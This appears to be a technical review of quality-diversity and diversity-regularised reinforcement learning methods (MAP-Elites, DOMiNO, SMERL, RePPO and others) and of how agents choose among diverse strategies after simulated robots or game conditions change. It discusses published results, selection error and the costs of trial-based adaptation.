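For a two-legged robot, the descriptor might be the share of time that each foot touches the ground. Suppose one policy walks normally, with each foot down 55% of the time, and a mutated copy of it limps, with one foot down 80% of the time and the other 30%. If the limp has a return of 400 and the best policy in its cell had a return of 350, the limp replaces that policy. The normal walk's return of 900 doesn't affect this, because the walk is in another cell.

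This local competition preserves unusual gaits that a strict near-optimality constraint would reject. It also preserves bad policies, since a policy keeps its cell until a better one reaches it. The resulting repertoire contains hundreds or thousands of policies of very uneven quality.

The number of cells grows quickly with the length of the descriptor. Fifty divisions for each of two feet give 2,500 cells, but the same grid for four feet would have more than six million. Random mutation is also inefficient for improving a neural network with many thousands of weights.

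The policy-gradient version of MAP-Elites, PGA-ME, addresses the second problem. It uses experience from all the evaluations to train a critic, a network that predicts the return from taking a given action in a given state. It still creates some new policies through random variation, but creates others by copying a stored policy and adjusting its weights in the direction that the critic predicts will raise the return. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran PGA-ME with 300 new policies per iteration, half from random variation and half from applying 100 gradient steps to a copied policy. The gradient steps aim only to raise the return, so PGA-ME still relies mostly on random variation to reach new cells. A later method, DCRL-ME, also gives the critic a target descriptor, which lets gradient steps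 aim for a particular kind of behaviour.

### Why a fixed weighting jumps between extremes

Adding the task reward and the diversity reward with fixed weights would be simpler, but a small change in the weights can switch the result from one extreme to the other. For example, three candidate strategies might each have a score for quality $Q$ and a score for difference $D$ from the strategies already in the set.

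| Candidate | $Q$ | $D$ | $0.7Q + 0.3D$ | $0.6Q + 0.4D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the best strategy | 1.0 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.60 |
| Good alternative | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.675 | 0.60 |
| Poor but unusual strategy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 | **0.70** |

A weight of 0.7 on quality selects the copy, while a weight of 0.6 selects the poor strategy. No weight selects the good alternative, although it is probably the one we want. Requiring a quality of at least 0.9 does select it, because it is the most different candidate that qualifies. DOMiNO's squared distances make jumps like the one from the copy to the poor strategy even more likely, since each further step away from a neighbour brings a larger reward than the step before.

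Zahavy and colleagues found such a jump when they trained sets of ten standing strategies. As they changed the fixed weights, the sets went abruptly from high diversity with no quality to high quality with no diversity. They also note that fixing the weight at the Lagrange multiplier's final value would not generally solve the problem. In the table, the switch happens at a weight of two-thirds on quality, where the copy and the poor strategy tie and the good alternative still loses to both.

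The same experiment compared DOMiNO's multipliers with SMERL's gate. Every set of strategies used DOMiNO's distance reward, so only the rule for combining the rewards differed. For each value of $\alpha$, the multipliers produced sets close to the best available combination of quality and diversity. SMERL's gate could match them when its bonus had the right size, but it often produced worse sets. The bonus size that worked best for ten strategies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes. A reversed gate, which removed the task reward whenever a strategy was good enough, also needed a well-chosen bonus.

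This is good evidence that multipliers are easier to tune than a gate. But the comparison left out SMERL's discriminator, so it doesn't compare the complete methods, and Zahavy and colleagues say they are not arguing that DOMiNO beats earlier work.

### Loose and tight constraints

Lowering $\alpha$ allows more strategies into the set, so it should also allow more diversity. Zahavy and colleagues confirmed this for sets of several sizes. For a given $\alpha$, training more strategies left the task reward about the same but reduced the distances between neighbours. In the variant with a chosen distance, $\alpha$ controlled quality and $\ell_0$ controlled diversity almost independently.

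Lowering $\alpha$ allows more diverse strategies, but not necessarily more useful ones. In the forest, $\alpha$ would have to fall to about two-thirds before the 60-step road qualified. At that level, an agent could also walk in circles for 40 steps and then take the usual left path. Both routes lose a similar amount of return compared with the direct path, but only the road avoids a tree on the left path.

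Kumar and colleagues trained the strategies without obstacles, but they chose the 10% tolerance over 20% and 30%, and set the size of the bonus, by testing single training runs on the cheetah with an obstacle in its way. In further single runs, the choice of tolerance mattered a good deal, and more for obstacles than for pushes.

### Estimating the best return

A near-optimality constraint compares each strategy's return with the best possible return, which is unknown for most tasks. SMERL first trains an ordinary agent and uses its return as $R^*$. This takes an extra training run, and an error in the estimate makes the constraint too loose or too strict. If the ordinary agent reaches 800 on a task where 1,000 is possible, a 10% tolerance admits strategies that reach only 720. If the estimate is so high that the latent-conditioned policy can't get within the tolerance, its strategies never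 receive a reward for being different.

DOMiNO instead trains one of its strategies on the task alone and uses that strategy's current average as $v^*$. This estimate changes throughout training, which can make the constraint unstable. Braun and colleagues stabilised the constraint by using the highest average that any strategy had reached so far, so $v^*$ could not fall. This improved both return and diversity, and also helped plain DOMiNO.

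Performance dropped when Braun and colleagues started with a better estimate, setting $v^*$ to the best return they had found in an earlier search. Their explanation is that a low estimate gives the strategies time to spread out before the constraint tightens, whereas a high one concentrates training on the task while the strategies are still similar.

Constraining strategies to a fraction of the best return also fails when returns are negative. For the cheetah whose best strategy scored −72, 90% of the best return is −65, which is higher than the best strategy's own score. The constraint then has to allow a fixed loss from the best return.

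### Solutions that exploration never finds

A diversity reward can only strengthen differences that appear during training. Differences appear easily in walking robots, because small changes to a gait usually give another workable gait. They appear less easily when bad solutions separate the good ones. A robot arm that has learned to press a button with its hand, for example, has to go through many movements that miss the button or hit its housing before it learns to press it with its elbow.

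Braun and colleagues tested DOMiNO on four such tasks, in which a robot arm moved a rod through a maze, pushed a cube, pressed a button or flipped a cube. Returns were mostly high, but diversity was low. In the maze, most strategies took the safe routes around the obstacles. On the button task, all five strategies in a set often used the same part of the arm, though that part varied between training runs.

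That last detail suggests that five policies trained separately could have been more varied than five trained together to be different. Braun and colleagues did not test this, but their result shows that rewarding policies for being different does not by itself make them diverse.

They address this by searching for complete movements before training any policies. An evolutionary algorithm generates smooth curves for the robot's commands, runs them, and keeps a set that is varied and nearly optimal. Because it changes an entire movement at once, it can jump from one solution to another without trying the movements in between. The second stage trains policies that can react to what happens. Half of each training batch comes from the best of these movements and half from new experience.

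Across the four tasks, this produced 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest alternative, with a similar return and the same total number of simulation steps. The second stage still needed the diversity reward, because the policies became similar again when Braun and colleagues trained on the varied movements with the task reward alone.

### The curse of diversity

Training several strategies also divides the available experience among them. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) found that sharing experience can weaken each member of a group, even though it seems to save effort.

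In one experiment, groups of ten agents took turns to act, one episode at a time. Each agent collected a tenth of the group's experience and learned from all of it. In most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks, the average group member did worse than a single agent that had as much experience as the whole group and a network the same size as one member's.

Group members may have done worse than a single agent because each learned mostly from actions it would not have taken itself. To check, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same data, with one agent collecting 90% of it and the other 10%. The 10% agent did much worse, by about as much as a group member did compared with a single agent. Varied data still seemed to help somewhat, since members of the groups of ten did better than the 10% agent.

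Letting the ten agents vote on each action, or averaging their actions, recovered much of the lost performance and often more. This may be why earlier researchers, who usually reported only the combined score, had missed the problem. But combining actions doesn't help an agent that has to pick one strategy after a perturbation. Averaging can even hurt when the strategies are distinct, because if one agent goes left around a tree and another goes right, their average action leads into the tree.

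Several simple fixes failed or had a cost:

- **Storing more past experience** helped on two of the robot tasks but not reliably in the Atari games.
- **Giving each agent more of its own data** did not help, even when at least half of its training batches came from its own episodes.
- **Using fewer agents or sharing network layers** made the individual agents better but also more alike, so voting helped less.

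Having each agent's network also predict the other agents' future rewards worked better. This extra task is meant to give the network a more general representation of the environment. On a simulated humanoid, it cut the gap between the single agent and the average group member from about 3,000 points to about 500. Lin and colleagues probably widened the original gap by limiting the stored experience in these tests to 200,000 steps, when a million is usual.

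The result does not transfer directly to SMERL, because the agents in these groups were not rewarded for differing from one another. SMERL also labels each stored step with the strategy that produced it, so a strategy learns mainly from its own episodes. The drawback is that each of five strategies gets only a fifth of the episodes.

Later work on groups of policies also favours limited sharing. In *SAPG* (2024), one leading policy learns from its own data plus an equal amount drawn from the other policies. Using all of the others' data made results significantly worse on two robot-hand tasks. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If the other policies behave too differently from the leader, it learns little from their data, and its updates become biased. The paper proposes limiting how far the other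 policies may drift from the leader, which suits training one good policy but not a set of distinct ones.

Sharing networks has its own risks. In *Can K Heads Explore Better Than One in Online Reinforcement Learning?*, Jha, Kar and colleagues show that policies based on diffusion or flow matching collapse into one if they learn from the same value network, because they all receive the same training signal. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that one shared policy got worse as it had to learn more distinct behaviours, while separate policies did not, and that a larger network did not fix this. Those behaviours were successive phases of a task rather than alternative solutions, so the result only suggests that latent-conditioned policies may have the same problem.

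### Training a small population directly

RePPO, which Hedayatian and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a behaviour descriptor that the designer chooses, as MAP-Elites does. It also trains a small set of policies and rewards them for behaving differently from one another, as DOMiNO does. Each policy has its own networks and learns only from its own experience, which avoids the problem of learning from other policies' actions.

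The method starts from an objective for the whole population:

$$\sum_i f_i - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j \rVert^2}{h^2}\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the return of policy $i$, $b_i$ is its descriptor, and $h$ sets how close two policies must be to count as similar. The first sum rewards good policies. The second subtracts a penalty for each similar pair, and the penalty is larger when both policies are good. Hedayatian and colleagues prove that a policy can follow the gradient of this objective by training on an ordinary reward,

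$$\tilde r_k = W_k\, r + c_k \cdot m$$

where $m$ holds the signals that make up the descriptor, such as whether each foot is on the ground, and $c_k$ points away from similar policies. If a policy's neighbours keep the left foot down more than it does, the policy gets a small reward for lifting that foot.

The exact version of this reward failed. On the humanoid, its best policy reached a return of only 282, compared with more than 8,000 for the working version. The task weight $W_k$ falls as a policy acquires similar neighbours, and it is already negative when the policy has three identical neighbours of equal quality. A negative weight rewards the policy for doing the task badly. RePPO therefore fixes the task weight at 1 and caps the strength of the push, so it no longer follows the objective exactly.

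The table compares RePPO with 32 policies trained independently using the same algorithm without the push. The number of distinct behaviours is an effective count, based only on how much each foot touches the ground. The figures leave out policies that scored below 10% of the best return from any method on the task, or 25% for the four-legged ant.

| Task | Mean return, independent | Mean return, RePPO | Distinct behaviours, independent | Distinct behaviours, RePPO |
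|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,683 | 3,011 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| Cheetah | 9,125 | 4,419 | 1.04 | 6.02 |
| Humanoid | 6,744 | 6,130 | 1.28 | 6.38 |
| Two-legged walker | 6,191 | 4,035 | 1.15 | 4.59 |

Training for diversity lowered the mean return by 9% on the humanoid and 52% on the cheetah, but the best policy in each population lost at most 7%. RePPO has no near-optimality constraint, so many of its cheetah gaits would fail a 90% requirement. The value of these slower gaits depends on how they perform after a perturbation, but the main experiments measured only quality and diversity in the original environment.

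RePPO had a higher product of mean return and diversity than four quality-diversity methods on all four tasks, although DCRL-ME came close on the cheetah and found more distinct behaviours on the ant and the walker. RePPO is also practical for large networks, because it trains a few dozen policies at most instead of storing thousands. However, its policies must share the total training experience. Doubling the number of humanoid policies from 32 to 64 without increasing that total raised the number of distinct behaviours from 6.3 to 7.0 but lowered the mean return from 6,200 to 5,522.

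The independently trained policies used their feet in almost the same way as one another on all four tasks. Independently trained policies varied more in four Atari games, where sets of eight showed between 1.5 and 2.5 distinct behaviours. A comparison set trained this way can therefore range from nearly uniform to fairly diverse, depending on the task.

Training policies to differ can also uncover a better solution. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, every independent policy patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO spread its policies over different depths, which was possible because the descriptor included depth. In four of five training runs, its best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independent one. Hedayatian and colleagues also used RePPO to train language models on mathematics, with descriptors for features such as the amount of code or formatting. These models differed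 mostly in how they presented solutions, and their accuracy was about one percentage point below that of independently trained models.

### The reward decides what counts as good

Near-optimality means only that a strategy earns close to the highest possible return. Kumar and colleagues warn that if the reward does not match what the designer wants, the different strategies that maximise it will not either. A diversity reward can make this problem worse because it encourages the agent to find every way of earning a high return, including unintended ones.

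Braun and colleagues deliberately produced such a mismatch by greatly increasing the penalty for collisions on the button task. DOMiNO's strategies then avoided the button and ended with returns near zero. The strategy reserved for the task presumably avoided it too. If so, doing nothing would have counted as near-optimal. The method that began by searching for complete movements still pressed the button, because it had found successful movements before the penalty could discourage them.

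A measure of diversity can easily reward the same kind of failure, as it did with the ant. The ant's reward includes a bonus for every moment it stays upright. Hedayatian and colleagues found that many policies in the quality-diversity repertoires stood almost still and held different combinations of legs off the ground. These counted as distinct behaviours under the foot-contact descriptor, and the bonus alone lifted them above the threshold of 10% of the best return. Raising the threshold to 25% removed them, but a higher threshold would not have helped if standing still had earned nearly as much as walking.

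## How a strategy is chosen once the environment has changed

Few-shot adaptation tries every strategy and keeps the best, so it requires no knowledge of what has changed. It also does not rely on training performance, which can be a poor guide. When Kumar and colleagues applied a moderate force to a simulated cheetah, the strategy that had performed best in training ranked fourth out of five. Across five strengths of force, four different strategies ranked first, so an agent using the best strategy for a weak force would often have had to switch under a stronger one.

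Sometimes the trials don't change which strategy is chosen. In the same published results, when the cheetah faced an obstacle, the strategy that was best in training stayed the best at every height, so an agent that never switched would have done just as well.

### What the trials cost

If each episode took a physical robot one minute, including resetting, SMERL's five trials would take five minutes, and the hundred that Zahavy and colleagues use for DOMiNO would take an hour and forty minutes.

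The reported scores leave this cost out. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* defines performance after $K$ trial episodes as the long-run average of the returns that follow:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\tau_{K+t})$$

Here $R(\tau_{K+t})$ is the return of the $t$-th episode after the trials. The trial episodes have no weight, which is reasonable if the change is permanent but not if it lasts only a few hours.

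Suppose that after a change, one of an agent's ten strategies earns a reward of 90 per episode and the other nine earn 30, while an ordinary agent's only policy earns 60. Trying each strategy once earns 360, compared with 600 for ten episodes of the ordinary policy. If the first agent then uses its best strategy, it earns 30 more per episode than the ordinary agent, so it catches up after eight more episodes. If it tries each strategy ten times first, catching up takes 80 more episodes.

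### Selection error

Repeated trials are useful because returns vary by chance. Suppose five strategies each have a true average return of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 from one episode to the next. If the agent runs each strategy once, the highest of the five returns will average about 123, assuming returns are normally distributed. But when the agent runs the winning strategy again, it will earn 100 on average, because that strategy won by chance.

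An experimenter who reported the winning trial score would therefore report a 23% improvement that does not exist. With ten equally good strategies, the false improvement would be about 31%, so larger sets would look more robust even if they contained only copies of one strategy.

Scoring the winning strategy again on fresh episodes removes this bias, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice. Suppose one of the five strategies has a true average score of 120 and the others still have 100.

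| Trials per strategy | Total trials | Chance of choosing the best strategy | Average return of the chosen strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 49% | 110 |
| 3 | 15 | 72% | 114 |
| 10 | 50 | 96% | 119 |

If the agent tries each strategy only once, it misses the better one about half the time and gets only half of the possible gain. A low few-shot score may therefore mean either that the set has no good strategy for the new conditions or that the agent had too few trials to recognise it. Reporting each strategy's average score over many episodes would show which explanation is correct.

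The number of trials an agent needs to choose a strategy depends on how noisy the returns are and how much they differ between strategies. One trial is enough to distinguish a robot that walks from one that falls over immediately. Kumar and colleagues reduce the noise by having each strategy take its average action during testing instead of sampling actions.

### Searching a continuous space of policies

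Trying every strategy is impossible if $z$, the input that selects a strategy, can take any value in a continuous range. In *Adaptable Agent Populations via a Generative Model of Policies*, Derek and Isola train a network whose $z$ can be any point on a sphere. They penalize the network when different values of $z$ give similar action probabilities in the same state. After the environment changes, the weights stay fixed and the agent searches for a good $z$.

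The search begins with random points and ranks them by score. In later episodes, it tries more random points, makes small changes to points in the top ten, or reruns one of those ten. In some reruns the new score replaces the old one, which removes some scores that were high only by luck. In its last quarter, the search adds no new points and uses the remaining trials to retest the highest-scoring ones.

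Derek and Isola tested the method in a grid world where agents must gather food to stay alive. They compared 200 episodes of search with 2,000 episodes of further training for an ordinary network. The table gives the agents' lifetimes in time steps.

| Change | Ordinary network, before further training | Ordinary network, after 2,000 episodes | Diverse network, after 200 search episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
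| Wall between agents and food | 40 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Food in the far corner of a larger map | 60 | 60 | 74 |
| Plentiful food that regrows slowly | 28.5 | 55.2 | 158 |

In the first two tests, further training failed for the ordinary network because it never reached the food and so had no success to learn from. The diverse network already had policies that tended to lead to different parts of the map, and one of these policies reached the food. In the third test, the search found a policy of eating only when health was low, which made the food last until more grew.

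The ordinary network also took $z$ as an input, and Derek and Isola ran the same search on it. The search rarely helped, because without the penalty no region of $z$ was better suited to the changed environment than any other. The result therefore depended on differences between the policies as well as on the extra trials.

The search did worse than the ordinary network when food was poor and agents had to gather it quickly. It also found no very successful policy when chickens, one of the two food sources, became poisonous. Derek and Isola suggest that ignoring half the food would have reduced reward too much in training. After they trained a network under a rule that made agents specialise in one food source, the search found policies that left the chickens alone.

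In a simple two-player soccer game, the change was a new opponent. The search found a policy that blocked an opponent who always ran straight ahead, and a policy that walked around an opponent who guarded the goal by moving up and down. Results varied so much between games that Derek and Isola advise averaging the results of several games for each $z$, which makes the search correspondingly slower.

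*Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* uses a simpler space, a straight line between two networks. If the networks have weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, each $z$ between 0 and 1 gives a policy with weights

$$\theta = z\,\theta_1 + (1-z)\,\theta_2$$

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a poor policy. In this method, the policies between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ work because training draws values of $z$ from the whole line and improves the return at each of them. A penalty keeps $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from becoming alike, but the training objective doesn't directly reward the policies for behaving differently.

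The main test used a simulated cheetah with 16 changes to its body, gravity or friction. Each policy got one trial. The table also includes a set of separate strategies trained on the task reward plus a discriminator reward like SMERL's, but without the gate.

| Policies available | No trials | 5 trials | 10 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary policy | 7,697 | – | – | – |
| Five independently trained policies | – | 9,410 | – | – |
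| Separate strategies with a diversity reward | – | 9,114 | 9,680 | 8,933 |
| Line of policies | – | 10,413 | 10,589 | 10,691 |

Five independent policies and five trials gave most of the improvement over one ordinary policy, but the policies took five times as much experience to train. The line did better still, winning on 14 of the 16 changes, and took about as much experience to train as one policy. It also allowed more trials without retraining, whereas the separate strategies had to be retrained for each set size and got worse when there were 20 of them.

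Extra trials raised the line's average only slightly, by 1.7% going from five to ten and by another 1% going from ten to twenty. Replacing the line with a triangle between three networks gave lower averages, even with 20 trials. A larger space gives the agent more policies to search through, but they may be no better suited to the new conditions.

Choosing among policies on the line also helped a simulated ant with broken sensors. With a fifth of its readings set to zero, the ordinary policy scored 1,026 and the best of five policies on the line scored 1,965. At half the usual gravity, the best of the five still improved on the ordinary policy, scoring −139 rather than −520, but no policy on the line handled weak gravity well.

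These searches use each trial mainly to score one policy. A robot with a large repertoire can learn more from each trial if the result also updates its predictions for similar strategies. Damaged physical robots have used this kind of Bayesian search to recover.

### Choosing without feedback

A chess player must choose a move without first trying it in the game. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, simulates possible continuations and uses a network to estimate how good they are. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) trained a version of it with ten players that share one latent-conditioned network. Nine received a DOMiNO-style reward for keeping their pieces, on average, on different squares from one another's, and the other, player 0, was trained only to win. Together the ten played as many training games as one ordinary AlphaZero.

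The researchers tested the players on puzzles that people had composed or collected because chess programs get them wrong. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes a well-known example by the mathematician Roger Penrose, in which black has stronger but awkwardly placed pieces. An experienced human playing white can reach a draw, but powerful programs rated the position as clearly better for black.

A smaller version of AlphaZero solved under 4% of a set of such positions, but 96% when it could practise from them without seeing the solutions. The puzzles were therefore within its abilities but too unlike the games it had learned from, so they are a fair test of changed conditions even though the rules of chess stay the same.

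Each of the ten players searches the position and proposes a move. If any proposal is right, the team has a solution, but checking which one is right requires knowing the answer. Zahavy and colleagues therefore tried rules that use only the players' own search results. Their preferred rule keeps every player whose estimated value is close to the highest, then picks the player with the *lowest* estimate in that group. The reason is again selection error, since the highest of several noisy estimates is probably too high.

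With the largest search budget, this rule improved on player 0 by 9.2% on one of five puzzle sets. On the other four, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.6% to a gain of 1.7%. A perfect choice of player would have solved more puzzles in every set, so another player had often found a solution when the one chosen by the rule had not.

Zahavy and colleagues also let player 0 search the same position repeatedly with different random seeds. For the same number of attempts, different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did, whether the final answer was chosen perfectly or by a practical rule. The advantage therefore did not come only from having several attempts.

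Full games against the ordinary AlphaZero, started from 74 openings, showed a similar gap between what the team could achieve and what a rule for choosing among its players could achieve. Player 0 was the strongest overall but not the best in any single opening, so choosing a player for each opening could help.

| Choice of player | Win rate | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Always player 0 | 54.25% | 29.6 |
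| Chosen for each opening from other games | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| Best for each opening, known in hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

The result in the middle row required far more trials than any of the robot experiments. For each opening, Zahavy and colleagues had 500 games per player. They held out one game, picked a player based on the players' records in the other 499, and scored that pick on the held-out game. Each choice among the ten players therefore used almost 5,000 games.

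The figure of 50.3 is probably a little too high, because a rule that picks the lowest of several close records favors players that won the held-out game. Suppose two players each won 300 of their 500 games, but only the first won the held-out game. Without that game, the first has 299 wins and the second has 300, so the rule picks the first. Picking the highest record has the opposite bias, and it gave an advantage of about 40 Elo. The true value probably lies between the two, which means selection captured between a third and two-thirds of the gain available in hindsight.

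### Switching during an episode

The methods described so far use one strategy for a whole episode. An agent that could switch strategies partway through wouldn't need to restart after each failure. In the forest, suppose the agent has walked 12 steps along the 20-step left path when it reaches a fallen tree. It can walk back and take the 25-step right path, for a total of 49 steps and a return of about 0.61. This is less than the 0.78 it would have received by starting on the right path, but more than the 0.55 for the 60-step road.

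To switch strategies, the agent must notice that its current one has failed. Its learned value estimates may not help, because they are high for the spot beside the tree, which was only eight steps from the far edge in training. A controller could instead switch after several steps without progress. The wait should be long enough for a strategy to recover if it can, but short enough to avoid wasting time.

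The new strategy also has to work from wherever the old one stopped. A policy that learned the right-hand path may never have visited the middle of the left-hand path, and may be unable to get from there to the right-hand one. The problem is worse for a walking robot, which may have to change gait with one foot in the air and its body tipping over.

Switching also did poorly in the chess study, where it happened within the program's search rather than between moves of a real game. Zahavy and colleagues used quick signals, such as a player's first estimate of a position, to decide which player should evaluate each position in the search. Using such signals to choose one player before the search began was no better than always using player 0.

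Part of the problem may be that each player's estimate predicts how the game will go if that player keeps playing. Combining estimates from different players then gives a forecast for a game that none of them would play. A robot controller that compares the predicted returns of several gaits could make the same mistake if it will soon switch gaits again.

### When a failed trial is final

In one extreme test of the line of policies, the simulated cheetah's torso was 50% larger and heavier, and only one of the policies tried kept it from falling. Experimenters can find that policy by trial and error in simulation, where falls do no damage, but a physical robot might break before they find it.

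Suppose one of five strategies works after a change, and each failed trial has a 10% chance of destroying the robot. Running all five once means four failures, which the robot survives with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%. If it tries them in random order and stops at the first one that works, its chance of survival rises to 82%. Running every strategy ten times would make the selection more accurate, but the 40 failures would reduce the robot's chance of survival to about 1.5%.

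If every failure is final, the robot survives only if its first choice works, and a random choice has a 20% chance of working. The robot could improve its chances by accurately predicting which gait will work. It might detect which motor has failed and choose a gait that doesn't use it, or run the trials in a simulator. But the simulator has to include the change, and the robot may not know what has changed.

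Some perturbations also happen only once, such as a person bumping into a robot, so the agent can't test its strategies against them first. In Kumar and colleagues' force tests, by contrast, the push acts on the same joint from the tenth to the fifteenth time step of every episode, so the agent can find out which strategy withstands it and use that strategy when the push recurs.

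## What happens when simulated robots are perturbed

Most tests of diverse strategies change a simulated walking robot's body or surroundings, then apply few-shot adaptation. Kumar et al. and Zahavy et al. also tested an ordinary single-policy agent under the same changes, so their results show whether their methods, SMERL and DOMiNO, improve on standard training.

Two other studies can rank diversity methods but cannot show that diversity is better than ordinary training, because neither tests ordinary agents under perturbations. Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, tested eight methods of building diverse sets. They also trained ordinary agents, but only to estimate the best return for SMERL. *AutoQD* compares six methods, all of which train a population.

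| Study | Simulated bodies | Main changes | Policies in a set | Ordinary policy tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Cheetah, walker, hopper | Obstacles, pushes, failed motors | 5 | Yes |
| Zahavy and colleagues | Two kinds of two-legged walker | Body, physics, motors, terrain | 10 | Yes |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | Ant, cheetah, walker | Gravity, leg strength, moved goals | 5, or up to 1,024 | No |
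| *AutoQD* | Two-legged walker | Friction, mass | 10, or up to 10,000 | No |

### Diverse sets against one ordinary policy

Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run to a goal, and a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper to move forward, with reward for speed up to a target. The tests varied the height of an obstacle, the strength of a push on one joint, and the length of a motor failure. In the longest failures, two of the hopper's three motors stopped working for 100 steps, half of its episode.

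SMERL's selected strategy did at least as well as the ordinary policy for every combination of robot and perturbation type. As the perturbations grew, the ordinary policy's return fell quickly and SMERL's fell more slowly, until every method failed on most tests. SMERL was also ahead under small perturbations, when an ordinary policy should still work, so part of its lead may have come from choosing among five strategies or from luck in training.

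Kumar and colleagues trained each method only three times, so their results could plausibly be due to luck. Their plots shade half a standard deviation on each side of the average. A 95% confidence interval from three runs would be about five times as wide, so small gaps between the curves may not reflect real differences between the methods.

SMERL was not the best method in every test. Training on a plain sum of the task and diversity rewards, without SMERL's gate, worked better for the walker with failed motors and somewhat better for the walker facing an obstacle. An adversarially trained policy withstood pushes and motor failures better than the ordinary policy, but did worse with obstacles. Its adversary had pushed its torso and feet throughout training, so the pushes in the test were not entirely new. It also trained for five times as many steps as the other methods.

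Kumar and colleagues tuned SMERL on the cheetah using an obstacle whose height falls within the range used in the final tests. The cheetah's obstacle results therefore don't test unseen changes, but the results for pushes, motor failures and the other two bodies do. Kumar and colleagues also tuned the plain sum and the adversarial training on that obstacle, so SMERL had no special advantage over those two.

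Zahavy and colleagues were stricter. They chose each method's settings using only its performance on the original task, picking the settings that produced the most diverse strategies that still performed well. They also repeated the training 20 times, which makes their averages much more reliable than averages of three runs.

DOMiNO's main tests used a two-legged body that had learned either to stand or to walk. Four of the five perturbations altered its body or physics, and the fifth repeatedly disabled two of its joints for a set time. Under small changes, DOMiNO's selected strategy did about as well as the single policy. Under large changes, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward.

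A ratio can make a poor result look impressive. If two agents both scored 900 before a change and then score 200 and 100, the first has twice the return of the second, but both have lost most of what they had. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also published the raw returns. These fell for every method as the changes grew, but DOMiNO's fell more slowly, so its advantage was not just an effect of dividing by a small number.

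DOMiNO's agent also had the benefit of 100 trial episodes. In a separate test, about 30 were enough to beat the single policy, and further trials soon stopped helping.

SMERL's gate was less robust than DOMiNO in these tests when Zahavy and colleagues set its bonus from the original task, and about as robust when they doubled the bonus. A designer could not have known to double it without testing perturbed robots, so a comparison that tunes SMERL on such robots shows its best performance. Fixed weights did worse than both methods at many settings, even though some of those weights were also chosen after tests on perturbed robots.

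Zahavy and colleagues modelled their motor failure on the one in the SMERL experiments, but the scores from the two studies are not directly comparable because the simulators and the rules for ending an episode early differ.

### Obstacles and rough ground

In these simulators, the legged robots cheetah, walker and hopper can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. They cannot go around an obstacle, so a second strategy helps only if it gets over the obstacle better than the first.

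Kumar and colleagues trained one agent that could choose its route, a point moving across an open square. Its six SMERL strategies followed clearly different paths to the goal, while ordinary training produced nearly straight paths almost every time. This example fits the theory best, but it is only an illustration because the published results show the paths and give no scores with an obstacle in the way.

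Zahavy and colleagues also tested a second two-legged walker, trained only on flat ground, on rough ground with stumps, pits or short flights of stairs. They relaxed the near-optimality constraint for this walker from 90% to 70% of the best return. They trained ten agents, then generated 30 random versions of each change at each level of severity.

DOMiNO's diverse set of policies helped with stumps and pits, but its return still dropped sharply. On stairs, it did no better than the single policy. Strategies that differ in how they cross flat ground may all lack the movement needed to climb a step, in which case they would all fail on stairs for the same reason.

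Changing the walker's leg proportions reduced performance more gradually, and diversity slowed the decline. Trials may be more informative for leg changes than for rough ground. A resized leg stays the same between episodes, so a trial shows how well a strategy suits that leg. On rough ground, the simulator generates new stumps or pits in each episode, so a strategy may have done well in one trial only because the terrain was easy.

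In hurdle tests, much also depends on the movements already in the set. Chalumeau and colleagues placed hurdles every three metres in front of the cheetah and trained a controller to choose a stored strategy every ten steps. The controller trained with the hurdles for 200 million steps, so this was not few-shot adaptation.

With the set of strategies from PGA-ME, the gradient-based version of MAP-Elites, the controller learned to clear several hurdles in a row. It did equally well with strategies trained on a plain sum of the task reward and DIAYN's diversity reward. Even after extensive practice at switching, the cheetah could not jump the hurdles with the other sets that Chalumeau and colleagues tried, whose strategies could not be combined into a jump.

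### Gravity and damaged legs

In their main experiments, Chalumeau and colleagues applied much larger changes than most earlier work. They trained a simulated ant, cheetah and walker to run forward, then varied gravity and the strength of the motors in one leg. Gravity went as low as a quarter of normal, and the motors ranged from no power to 4.5 times their usual strength.

Four of the eight methods build repertoires: MAP-Elites, PGA-ME, and a variant of each that learns its own behaviour descriptor from recorded movements. The other four each train five strategies with a mutual-information reward. Two of these use SMERL's gate and two simply sum the rewards. In each pair, one method uses DIAYN's diversity reward and the other uses the reward from DADS, which favours strategies whose movements are predictable but differ from one another.

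Chalumeau and colleagues trained every method five times. When they changed gravity or motor strength by less than 50%, PGA-ME did about as well as the mutual-information methods, and under larger changes it usually did better. At a quarter of normal gravity, PGA-ME lost at most 40% of its return, while the mutual-information methods lost at least 60%. A quality-diversity method did best of the eight methods in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases.

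PGA-ME also comes out ahead in absolute returns, which are worth checking because percentage losses can mislead when methods start from different returns. On the ant, PGA-ME's best policy scored about 1,450 before the perturbation, and the best mutual-information policy scored about 1,710. A 40% loss would leave PGA-ME with about 870, and a 60% loss would leave the mutual-information policy with about 684. The same calculation favours PGA-ME on the cheetah and the walker.

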